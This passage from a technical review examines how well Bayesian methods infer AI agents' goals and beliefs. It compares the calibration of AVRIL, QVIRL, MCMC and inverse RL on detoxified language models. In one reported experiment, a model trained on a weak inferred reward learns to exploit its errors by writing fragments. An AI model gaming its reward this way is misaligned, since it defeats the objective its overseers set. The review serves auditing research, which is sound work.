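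Laplante and colleagues (2026) also find overconfidence when simulations are scarce. Calibration is better with many simulations. Using a related test based on distances from random points, *GenSBI* (2026) reports coverage close to the nominal levels on five standard test problems for networks trained on a million simulations. Regier notes that the problem he describes doesn't arise if the simulator is fast enough to supply new examples at every training step. An observer can simulate a million planning agents in a small gridworld but can't train a million neural networks by reinforcement learning, so overconfidence is most likely with the most realistic agents.

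Good average coverage can also hide errors at particular true values. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, trained networks on 800 simulations of the universe to infer one number about its early state. The networks passed SBC. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 other simulations from a public collection, all with a true value of zero. The 68% intervals covered zero in only 58 to 62% of these simulations, depending on the data used, and the 95% intervals in 91 to 96%. Even an exact posterior can miss its stated coverage at a single true value, but the 68% intervals from a conventional method with an explicit likelihood covered zero in 70 to 73% of the same simulations. This suggests that the networks' posteriors were too concentrated in the middle.

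### Is overconfidence worse than underconfidence?

Hermans and colleagues argue that posteriors should err on the side of being too wide, whatever the simulation budget. Scientists use credible regions to rule out values, and wrongly ruling out the true value can misdirect research. Failing to rule out a false value does much less damage. Delaunoy connects this argument to Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories, which makes a false refutation the error to avoid.

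The argument fits some uses of goal inference. If an observer wrongly rules out that an agent is heading for the right-hand end of the level, the agent may never be tested on a level where the coin has been moved, whereas wrongly keeping the possibility open only adds one more test.

But this isn't true of every way of scoring a posterior. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) compare forecasts whose variance is half or double the correct value. Both scores below are best on average when the forecast is exactly right. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the average penalties relative to a perfect forecast are as follows.

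| Score | Variance half the correct value | Variance double the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.153 | 0.097 |
| Continuous ranked probability | 0.014 | 0.020 |

The logarithmic score depends on the forecast's density at the true value and penalises the narrow forecast more. The continuous ranked probability score measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome, and penalises the wide forecast more.

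Underconfidence can also waste most of the evidence. Alokda and colleagues gave their networks two kinds of measurement, separately and together. With the conventional method, the posterior from the combined data was at least as narrow as the posterior from either kind alone in 84.3% of simulations. With the networks, this happened in only 6.7%, even though the combined posterior had passed the coverage tests.

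The harm done by each kind of wrong decision matters too. Suppose again that releasing an agent with the wrong goal does nine times as much harm as holding a sound one, so the auditor should hold any agent with more than a 10% chance of having the wrong goal. Of 100 agents, 90 have a 2% chance and 10 have a 20% chance. An overconfident auditor who puts every agent below 10% releases them all. Compared with the best decisions, this adds an expected 10 units of harm, where one unit is the harm of holding a sound agent. An underconfident auditor who puts every agent above 10% holds them all, which adds an expected 72 units. Underconfidence does more harm here, despite the nine-to-one ratio, because most of the agents are safe.

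So Hermans and colleagues are right when it is hard to reverse the mistake of ruling something out and more evidence is easy to get. Their argument doesn't show that a wider posterior is better in itself, because an observer who never learns anything from behaviour also never wrongly rules anything out.

### How many agents the check needs

For SBC on goal inference, the simplest simulated agent is a planner. The observer draws a reward function from the prior, computes the action values and samples actions from the Boltzmann-rational model. This tests whether the inference program computes the right posterior under its own assumptions, but not whether real agents choose actions as the model assumes.

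A more demanding test is to draw a reward function, train a neural network on it and infer the goal from the network's behaviour. The training reward is an unreliable label for the network's goal, as it was for the CoinRun agents, so the observer would have to establish each agent's actual goal separately, for example on levels where the candidate goals require different actions. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since SBC doesn't show whether the computation or the model of the agent is at fault. It is therefore best to run the test with planners first.

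The inference alone can take a long time. The table uses the running times that Bajgar and colleagues measured, with 100 independent draws per agent on the grid.

| Problem and method | One agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144-square grid, ValueWalk | 77 seconds | 2 hours | 21 hours |
| 144-square grid, PolicyWalk | 7 hours | 28 days | 285 days |
| Control tasks, ValueWalk | 2–19 hours | 8–79 days | 83–792 days |
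| Control tasks, variational method | 1–5 minutes | 2–8 hours | 17–83 hours |

The agents are independent, so the observer can divide the work among many computers. If each agent also takes an hour to train, 1,000 agents add about 42 days of computing. A neural posterior estimator would make each inference almost instant, but it needs its own training agents, and the smallest number of training simulations that Hermans and colleagues tested was 1,024. Agent models that take an agent's parameters as an input can greatly reduce the computing needed to produce simulated agents.

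The observer can measure coverage more precisely with more agents. If 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, the measured coverage has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / n}$ for $n$ agents, which is 3 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.9 for 1,000. About 95% of measurements would then fall between 84 and 96% with 100 agents, and between 88 and 92% with 1,000.

A hundred agents are plenty to detect the 51% coverage that the mean-field approximation gave for the coin weight, but too few to detect smaller errors reliably. If the true coverage is 85%, a test at the 5% level would detect the shortfall only about a third of the time with 100 agents, and almost always with 1,000. At about 20 cases per bar, a histogram can have only five bars with 100 agents, compared with 50 with 1,000.

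All these figures are for coverage averaged over every kind of behaviour the prior can produce, but an auditor usually cares about one agent. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes local tests that check coverage for particular observations. These tests often need many more simulations, and some need an extra neural network that can introduce its own errors. A simpler option is to keep only the simulated agents that behaved much like the real one. If 5% of 1,000 agents did, the observer has 50 cases left, and the standard error of the coverage estimate for 90% intervals rises to 4.2 percentage points.

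## How inferred reward functions fare in calibration tests

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues ran a coverage test with 100 simulated agents, comparing two fast variational methods with MCMC sampling in gridworlds. One method's 90% intervals contained the true reward about 90% of the time, while the other's missed it almost half the time. For language models, Bou and colleagues instead tested whether an inferred objective predicts preferences with the right confidence.

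### One value function for many rewards

The overconfident method is Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to infer doctors' goals from hospital records, where solving a planning problem for each of thousands of reward functions would take far too long. AVRIL instead trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward. The other outputs a single number for the value of each action, and these values predict the demonstrated actions. For each demonstrated step from $s$ to $s'$, AVRIL maximises

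$$\log p(a \mid s, Q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda \log q\bigl(Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

The first term is high when the values $Q$ predict the demonstrated action. The second keeps the reward distribution $q$ close to the prior $p$. The third connects the two networks by making $q$ favour the reward that the values imply, $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

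Each reward function has its own action values, so an observer who is unsure about the reward should also be unsure about the action values. AVRIL has only one set of action values, and the third term pulls the reward distribution towards the one reward they imply. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that learning a single value function alongside a distribution over rewards is "theoretically suspect".

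A short calculation shows what this does to the width. Suppose a reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the values imply a reward of 0. The part of the objective that depends on the posterior variance $v$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)\log v - \tfrac{1}{2}v$$

which is highest at $v = 1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ near 0, AVRIL returns the prior, and with $\lambda$ at 1 or above, the variance collapses to zero. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the answer, so in this case the width depends on a setting of the program and not on the evidence.

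Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on a grid of nine squares, where the prior for each reward had a standard deviation of 66. According to MCMC, the posterior standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. With $\lambda = 0.2$, five of its nine standard deviations were below 0.2, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, eight were below 0.001. These results would fit a program that counts the third term for all five actions in a square but the prior term only once, because the variance would then reach zero at $\lambda = 0.2$. In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues had already found that the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

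Chan and van der Schaar checked the uncertainty estimates of their method, AVRIL, using heat maps of a gridworld. The standard deviations were highest in the squares the demonstrations rarely visited, as they should be. But the heat maps were scaled, so they could show where the standard deviations were larger but not whether they were large enough.

### A distribution over action values

Bajgar and colleagues' own method, Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), starts from a distribution over the action values and derives the rewards from it. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. QVIRL correlates the values of two actions more strongly when their embeddings are more similar. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over all the action values.

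The correlations matter because a reward is the difference between two values that usually rise and fall together. If an action leads to a known next state with value $V$, its reward is $Q - \gamma V$, with variance

$$\sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q, V) + \gamma^2 \sigma_V^2$$

Suppose both values have a standard deviation of 10, their correlation is 0.95 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 3.2. An approximation that kept the same standard deviations but treated the values as independent would give 13.5. Behaviour creates such correlations because the demonstrated choices in a state show how the available actions compare but not how valuable they are overall.

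QVIRL needs two further approximations. The value of the next state is the maximum of several normally distributed action values, and a maximum of normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution by taking the actions two at a time and matching the mean and variance of their maximum. It also uses a formula to approximate the Boltzmann-rational probability of each observed action, averaged over the action values it considers possible.

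That average makes QVIRL's objective slightly different from the usual variational one, which averages the logarithm of an action's probability. QVIRL instead takes the logarithm of the average probability. For a posterior split evenly between values that give the observed action a probability of 99% and values that give it 1%, the usual objective gives −2.3 and QVIRL's gives −0.7. QVIRL therefore penalises uncertainty less, which should make its posteriors wider. Some of its good coverage may come from this choice rather than from the correlations.

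### One hundred gridworlds

Each test world was a grid of 64 squares with five actions, and 10% of the time a random action replaced the intended one. Bajgar and colleagues drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A simulated expert with a rationality coefficient of 2 then gave five demonstrations of up to five steps. As a reference, they used 5,000 posterior samples from ValueWalk, the MCMC method. To make the comparison fair, they ran AVRIL with the known environment and chose the $\lambda$ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other worlds.

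| Measure | MCMC | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from the MCMC posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference from the MCMC policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The distance in the fourth row is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row is the total variation distance between the action probabilities that each posterior predicts.

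AVRIL is overconfident. If all its posteriors were too narrow by the same factor, coverage of 52.1% would imply standard deviations about 43% of the correct size, and with normal errors the log-density would be about −3.8. The actual log-density was −7.57, so some posteriors must have been much narrower than 43% of the correct width. Bajgar and colleagues' plots also show means that are too close to the prior.

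QVIRL did far better on the first four measures, but its predicted policy was only slightly closer to the MCMC policy than AVRIL's was. A policy depends on many rewards, while the first row tests each reward separately. Intervals can be correct for individual quantities but wrong for their combinations, as in the coin and gem example.

MCMC's 88.8% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so its shortfall from 90% is probably not due to chance. One possible cause is a small mismatch in the prior. In the generated worlds, the 10% of squares with the highest rewards were terminal, meaning that the episode ends there. The inference methods were given the locations of the terminal squares, but their prior didn't link those squares to high rewards. Even an exact posterior based on that prior can deviate from 90%, so QVIRL's slightly better figure doesn't mean it is the more accurate method.

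### How much of the coverage came from the prior

Five demonstrations of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 squares. The observer can still learn something about the other 39, for example because an expert who walks away from a square probably doesn't expect a large reward there. But for many of them the posterior must be close to the prior, from which the true rewards were drawn. If a method took its 90% intervals from the prior on those 39 squares, and its intervals contained the true reward on only 80% of the other 25, its total coverage would still be 86%.

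The demonstrations improved MCMC's log-density only slightly. An observer who ignored them and returned the prior would have 90% coverage and an average log-density of −2.52, compared with −2.43 for MCMC. Correctly narrowing every interval by 8% would give the same gain of about 0.09. The small gain isn't a failure of MCMC, since 25 actions provide little information about 64 rewards. But coverage near 90% was easy to achieve in this test, and AVRIL did much worse than returning the prior would have.

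The test would have been more demanding if it had used longer demonstrations or reported coverage separately for visited and unvisited squares. The observer also knew the expert's true rationality coefficient. Bajgar and colleagues varied the assumed coefficient in a separate experiment, but they measured how well QVIRL predicted the best action, not how often its intervals contained the true reward.

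### Cautious policies and useful questions

One of Bajgar and colleagues' examples shows how the width of a posterior can change a decision. A robot in the corner of a small grid can reach the goal through a square whose reward it doesn't know, or take a detour around that square. Using the posterior mean, the short route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the robot takes the short route. If it cautiously assumes a reward two standard deviations below the mean, the short route is worth 2.7 and the robot takes the detour. With a posterior half as wide, the short route would be worth about 5.3 under the same cautious rule, slightly more than the detour, so the robot would take it.

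On the 100 gridworlds, the researchers compared policies that maximise the average return with policies that maximise the average return over the worst 10% of cases in the posterior. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. For the last two columns, they judged every policy using the MCMC posterior.

| Method and aim | Return under the true reward | Average return under the MCMC posterior | Average of the worst 10% |
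|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| MCMC, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

Caution lowered QVIRL's average return by 16.8 points and raised its return in the worst cases by only 0.7 points, a gain well within the standard errors of 3 to 4 points. With MCMC, caution reduced the average by 4.4 points and improved the worst cases by 2.2. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. So QVIRL's posterior was not reliable for judging the worst outcomes of a whole policy, even though its coverage for individual rewards was 90.1%.

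AVRIL's ordinary policy did worse than random, but its cautious policy gained almost 59 points under the true reward. This suggests that AVRIL's intervals, though much too narrow, still carried some information about which squares were uncertain. That would match the heat maps.

An observer can also use a posterior to choose which demonstration to request next. In the gridworlds, the researchers used each method to request up to 30 demonstrations, choosing the starting squares expected to give the most information about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched MCMC, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft task, choosing demonstrations with QVIRL worked substantially better than choosing them at random. That task had no MCMC reference, so the result shows that QVIRL's uncertainty is useful but not that it is the right size.

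### Beyond gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL on a highway driving simulator and two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. In these environments and on Lunar Lander, they measured how well the resulting policies performed and how much probability the methods gave to held-out expert actions. On Pong, QVIRL's average log-likelihood for these actions was −2.1, compared with −8.8 for AVRIL. Confident mistakes sharply lower the log-likelihood, so this is good evidence that QVIRL predicts actions less overconfidently. Log-likelihood doesn't test coverage of the reward, because very different rewards can predict the same actions.

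The gridworld coverage may also not carry over to larger environments. In the gridworlds, QVIRL could compare its posterior with the prior over every state and action, and Bayes' rule fixed the relative weight of the prior and the evidence. In larger environments, it can compare them only at sampled states, and it needs an added weight for the prior term, which affects the width of the posterior. On Lunar Lander and the highway, the program also adjusted the prior's width during training. Researchers could measure coverage in these two games because the true reward functions are available, and the test would be much harder because the prior didn't generate those rewards.

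### What a detoxified language model optimises

Bou and colleagues applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models whose training objective they knew. They first trained small models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters in the main experiments, to write less toxic text, using reinforcement learning with a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that objective by comparing each detoxified model's writing with the original model's.

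For each prompt, the observer sees a completion $o^+$ of about 20 tokens from the detoxified model and a completion $o^-$ from the original. A language model turns each completion into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$ by averaging its internal states over the text. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these numbers, $\theta^\top \phi(o)$, and the observer infers the weights $\theta$. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference in reward:

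$$p(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale with the same role as the rationality coefficient. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the posterior is a mean-field normal approximation. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

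The researchers measured calibration for both the probability that $o^+$ is preferred to $o^-$ and the probability that a single text is toxic. Among the smaller models, calibration generally improved with size. Some of the smallest were calibrated but could hardly tell the texts apart, like the constant observer who gave 70% for every agent. The researchers later added an 8-billion-parameter model and a second task, in which the training reward came from a model that scores helpfulness.

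| Task and model size | Correct pairs | ECE for pairs | ECE for single texts | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.043 | 0.094 | −897 |
| Toxicity, 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.046 | 0.052 | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness, 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.033 | 0.056 | −778 |
| Helpfulness, 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.044 | 0.071 | −1,184 |

A lower log-determinant of the covariance matrix means a narrower posterior. All the calibration errors are small. But three of the four errors rose from the second-largest model to the largest, so Bou and colleagues' conclusion that calibration improves with size doesn't hold between those two.

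The pairwise figures also need some caution because the accuracies and Brier scores are inconsistent. For the 1-billion-parameter model on toxicity, the reward ranks 24.8% of pairs wrongly. It gives the correct answer in each of those pairs a probability below one half, so each pair adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error. The Brier score must then be at least 0.062 (0.248 × 0.25), but the published score is 0.053. The other three pairwise Brier scores are also too low for their accuracies. The accuracies and Brier scores must therefore come from different probabilities or different labels.

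One possible explanation is Platt scaling, which Bou and colleagues say they used for their measures of reliability. This method uses examples with known answers to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. An ECE measured afterwards describes the rescaled probabilities, not the posterior. The posterior's own predictions seem to have been overconfident. By the third round, the median pair's predictive entropy was close to zero, so the model was nearly certain about at least half the pairs. With 75% of pairs correct overall, those predictions could be calibrated only if the model was right about all of those pairs and no better than chance on the rest.

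### Calibrated preferences and uncertain weights

Bou and colleagues describe the result as a calibrated posterior over objectives. Even a perfect ECE for preferences would not establish that, because it tests predictions about pairs of texts, not the intervals for the reward weights. These predictions depend only on $\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))$, so a posterior can predict the pairs well while being wrongly certain about combinations of weights that the pairs don't test, as with the coins and gems. The mean-field approximation makes this error likely, because the internal states of a language model are usually correlated.

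In defence of the measure, Bou and colleagues regard comparative judgements as the core of an audit. An auditor who only wants to know which of two similar texts scores higher under the model's objective needs calibrated preferences, not the individual weights. The weights also have no true values to be checked against, because the toxicity classifier isn't a weighted sum of the language model's features.

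The researchers could still run two coverage tests. Applying simulation-based calibration checking to the weights would test the mean-field approximation. Comparing the inferred distribution of each text's reward with the classifier's score, after matching the scales, would test the whole method on real text.

### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues treat a falling log-determinant as direct evidence that fewer reward functions remain plausible. If the posterior became wider in some round, they would take it as a sign of conflicting evidence or a wrong model. But their own model rules this out. For the best mean-field fit, the variance of weight $i$ changes from $v_i$ to $v_i'$ in each round according to

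$$\frac{1}{v_i'} = \frac{1}{v_i} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\Delta\phi_i)^2\; \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ between the two texts and $p$ is the predicted probability of the preference. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so the variance can never grow, whatever the pairs contain. A widening posterior would only show that the optimisation had not finished.

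Conflicting evidence can even make the posterior narrower. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a pair that the model rates at even odds and 0.05 for one that it predicts with 95% confidence, so, all else equal, a pair that the model can't predict shrinks the variance about five times as much as one that fits well. The log-determinant would fall in every round even if an auditor shuffled the labels at random.

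The main evidence for the sequential procedure is a comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model, where the log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates effectively eliminate the ambiguity in the reward. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive at once or in five parts, because the product of the likelihoods is the same.

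The difference must therefore come from more data or from the approximation. Bou and colleagues don't state how many pairs the single round used. If it used all of them, the likely causes are the mean-field approximation and the optimisation, since five rounds take 15,000 training steps and a single round takes 3,000. If it used a fifth of them, the five-round posterior is narrower because it had five times the data.

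The numbers fit the second explanation. The model's internal states have 2,048 dimensions. If each dimension has its own weight, a log-determinant of −196 averages −0.096 per weight. With a prior variance of 1, one round would then have increased the precision of a typical weight by 10%. Five such rounds would increase it by 50%, giving a log-determinant of about −830, not far from −897. Bou and colleagues also use "single-round inference" elsewhere for the posterior after the first of the five rounds.

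Dividing by the number of weights also makes the fall look smaller. From −196 to −897, the variance of a typical weight falls by 29% and its standard deviation by only 16%. The same adjustment reverses the comparison between model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 dimensions, so its −1,285 is an average of −0.31 per weight, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. The larger model's weights are therefore less certain on average, although Bou and colleagues take its lower total as a sign that its reward is easier to identify.

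Their case for the sequential procedure also rests on results other than the log-determinant. Between one round and five, the uncertainty about single texts that comes from not knowing the weights fell by almost half. The AUROC for recognising toxic texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83, although the share of correctly ranked pairs fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. They also found a clear difference when they trained with the inferred rewards.

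### Training a model on the inferred reward

In this last test, Bou and colleagues trained the original language model by reinforcement learning, using the mean of the inferred reward distribution instead of the toxicity classifier. If the inferred reward captures the real objective, the new model should become about as harmless as one trained on the classifier.

Training with the rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as training with the classifier, averaged over five runs, and the completions stayed fluent and relevant. When trained with the reward from the first round, the model learned to exploit errors in the reward. It avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was also worse. Bou and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that remained after one round.

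This is the most persuasive part of the study, because reinforcement learning searches for texts where the inferred reward is wrong. A reward that still works after this search must be right about more than the original pairs. But the training used only the posterior mean. Two posteriors with the same mean would produce the same model even if one were ten times as wide, so the test provides no evidence about calibration. The model could have improved after the first round because more pairs gave a better estimate of the mean. To test the widths, one could subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the first round's reward and see whether the model still learned to write fragments.

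### Uncertainty far from the training data

Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's inferred reward and its Mahalanobis distance from the training texts. This distance measures how unusual a text's features are, given how those features vary and correlate in the training data. They conclude that the method can identify unfamiliar text, for which its inferred reward shouldn't be trusted.

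Much of this correlation may follow from the choice of a linear model. The variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \phi(o)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(o)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights. Bou and colleagues rescaled the features to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. If the features were also uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be $\phi(o)^\top\phi(o)$. With equal variances for all the weights, as in the prior, the reward variance would be exactly proportional to it. The correlation between the variance and the squared distance would then be 1 before the observer had seen a single preference.

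The relationship isn't automatic in this exact form, because real features are correlated and the weights' variances differ after training. One could compute the same correlation for the prior to see how much of the relationship is built in. It would be more useful to test whether the inferred reward disagrees with the toxicity classifier more often where the reward's variance is high.

It is reasonable for a model's uncertainty to grow far from the data, even if its designers built this in, and Bou and colleagues show that it can be useful. They inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward did this with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score. They don't report a result for the Mahalanobis distance, which can be computed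 without an inferred reward. Given the correlation of 0.989, it would probably have detected the markers about as well.

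## Estimating what an agent believes

An agent's beliefs are harder to infer than its goal. An observer can usually treat the goal as fixed and combine the evidence from all of the agent's actions, but beliefs change whenever the agent sees something new, so only a few actions may bear on each one. The observer may not even know what the agent saw. Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate, because an agent acting on a mistaken belief can look like an agent that wants something else.

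### A mistaken belief or a different goal

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an agent that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains any. The agent gets a reward of 1 for food and loses a little reward when it travels or presses the button that opens a box.

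If we ignore later consequences, the value of a press is the agent's probability that there is food minus the cost of pressing. An agent with a probability of 0.6 and a cost of 0.3 values a press at 0.3, and so does an agent with a probability of 0.7 and a cost of 0.4. With a rationality coefficient of 5, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation, both agents press rather than wait 82% of the time.

To tell the two agents apart, the observer needs a situation in which they have the same beliefs. Just after opening a box, both agents know it is empty, so another press is worth −0.3 to the first and −0.4 to the second. They then press 18% and 12% of the time, and the observer would need to see roughly a hundred such moments to distinguish them.

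A similar trade-off appears in Wu and colleagues' results from 5,000 time steps of behaviour. The fitted agent seems to have expected food somewhat more often than the simulated agent did, with a higher cost of pressing making up for the difference. A new agent simulated with the fitted values took each action about as often as the original. Matching behaviour was therefore not enough to show that the inferred beliefs were exactly right.

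### Goals and beliefs in one posterior

The observer can account for this trade-off by inferring goals and beliefs together. Let $\theta$ contain the parameters of the agent's reward function and world model. At each step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, updates its belief to $b_t$ and takes action $a_t$. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, point out that the experimenter typically knows the state of the task but not the agent's belief, while the agent sees only part of the state. The joint posterior is

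$$p(\theta, o_{1:T}, b_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; p(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, \theta)\; p(a_t \mid b_t, \theta)$$

The three factors after the prior describe what the agent sees, how it updates its belief and how it acts on that belief. The probabilities of the world's own changes don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out.

To report a distribution over beliefs alone, the observer has to average over $\theta$. Fixing $\theta$ at its best estimate makes the distribution too narrow. Suppose the behaviour shows that the agent's probability of food minus its cost of pressing is exactly 0.3, and the observer estimates the cost as 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate of the agent's belief then also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the observer fixes the cost at 0.3, the belief appears to be exactly 0.6.

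### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control assumes that the agent acts sensibly given its own world model, which may be wrong, and searches for the $\theta$ that best explains its behaviour. Wu and colleagues' version divides beliefs into a limited number of levels and assumes that the observer sees everything the agent sees. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to continuous movement and to observations that only the agent has.

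Their method has two stages. In the first, they use reinforcement learning to train a single policy network that takes $\theta$ and the agent's belief as inputs. Each training episode uses a new $\theta$, so the network learns how agents with many different goals and world models should act. The observer then doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate $\theta$. The agent's belief is a normal distribution over the state of the world. The extended Kalman filter, a standard approximation, updates this distribution after each observation.

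In the second stage, the observer starts with a guess at $\theta$ and simulates 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have received. The observer then adjusts $\theta$ to make those observations and the recorded actions more probable, and repeats the simulation and adjustment until $\theta$ converges.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A "firefly" flashes briefly, and the agent has to steer to where it was, with only a noisy sense of its own speed. From 500 trials of about 5 to 15 steps each, the method recovered parameters close to the simulated agent's true ones.

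The method returns a point estimate of $\theta$ rather than a distribution, so it gives no intervals whose coverage could be measured. Wu and colleagues also compute a distribution over the agent's changing beliefs, which they call a posterior over the agent's own posterior. It correlates strongly with the true beliefs, but it is computed with $\theta$ fixed at its estimates, so it leaves out uncertainty about $\theta$.

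Simulation-based calibration checking would take much less compute with the trained network, because an observer could simulate a thousand agents without training a thousand networks. The observer would also have to replace the search for the best $\theta$ with a method that returns a posterior, such as MCMC.

### One number behind sixteen answers

With a language model, the observer can ask about a belief directly, but different questions may get inconsistent answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief can explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

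- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher average result

Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, two for a judgement on a five-point scale, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision. Many of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. For example, a model should screen a patient when the probability of disease is above 20%, whether the prompt sets that threshold directly, offers a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or makes a missed case four times as bad as a needless test.

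For case $i$, the latent belief $z_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a prior that the researchers fit to the data. The probability that the model answers yes to decision $j$ is given by

$$\text{logit}\, \Pr(a_{ij} = 1 \mid z_i) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z_i), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$. The parameter $\beta_j$ describes how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and $\alpha_j$ shifts the threshold for saying yes. The probability that the model states follows a beta distribution with mean $z_i$ and precision $\phi$:

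$$a_{i,\text{prob}} \mid z_i \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(z_i\phi,\,(1-z_i)\phi\bigr)$$

The two answers on a five-point scale follow a similar formula to the decisions. Given some of the answers, $O$, and the fitted parameters, the observer's posterior is

$$p(z_i \mid a_{i,O}) \propto p(z_i) \prod_{j \in O} \Pr(a_{ij} \mid z_i)$$

Smolin and Wilder used models' three probability judgements to predict their 13 decisions, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions depended more on the wording. For instance, weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

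For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Adding a second latent number for each case made almost no difference to the predictions. This is good evidence that a single degree of belief usefully summarizes how capable models answer these questions.

High concordance and explained variance don't show that the posterior over $z_i$ has the right width. Concordance depends only on the order of the predictions, and explained variance depends on their averages, so both could be high even if the posteriors were far too narrow. The researchers also fix the parameters at their best fit to about 320 training cases per domain. An error in $\alpha_j$ would shift the estimated beliefs in every case without making any interval wider.

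The equations define $z_i$ as the average stated probability, which makes a coverage test possible. An observer could infer a 90% interval for $z_i$ from the 13 decisions, then ask for the probability a hundred times in separate conversations and average the answers. Repeating this over many cases would show how often the interval contains the average.

### When the answers share their errors

As with repeated actions, multiplying the probabilities counts the same evidence more than once if the answers' errors are correlated.

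To see how much this matters, suppose each answer measures the log-odds of the belief with an error of variance 1, and the observer has a flat prior. With $n$ answers, the observer reports a posterior variance of $1/n$. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the actual variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For 16 answers, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent answers | Coverage of 90% intervals |
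|---|---|---|
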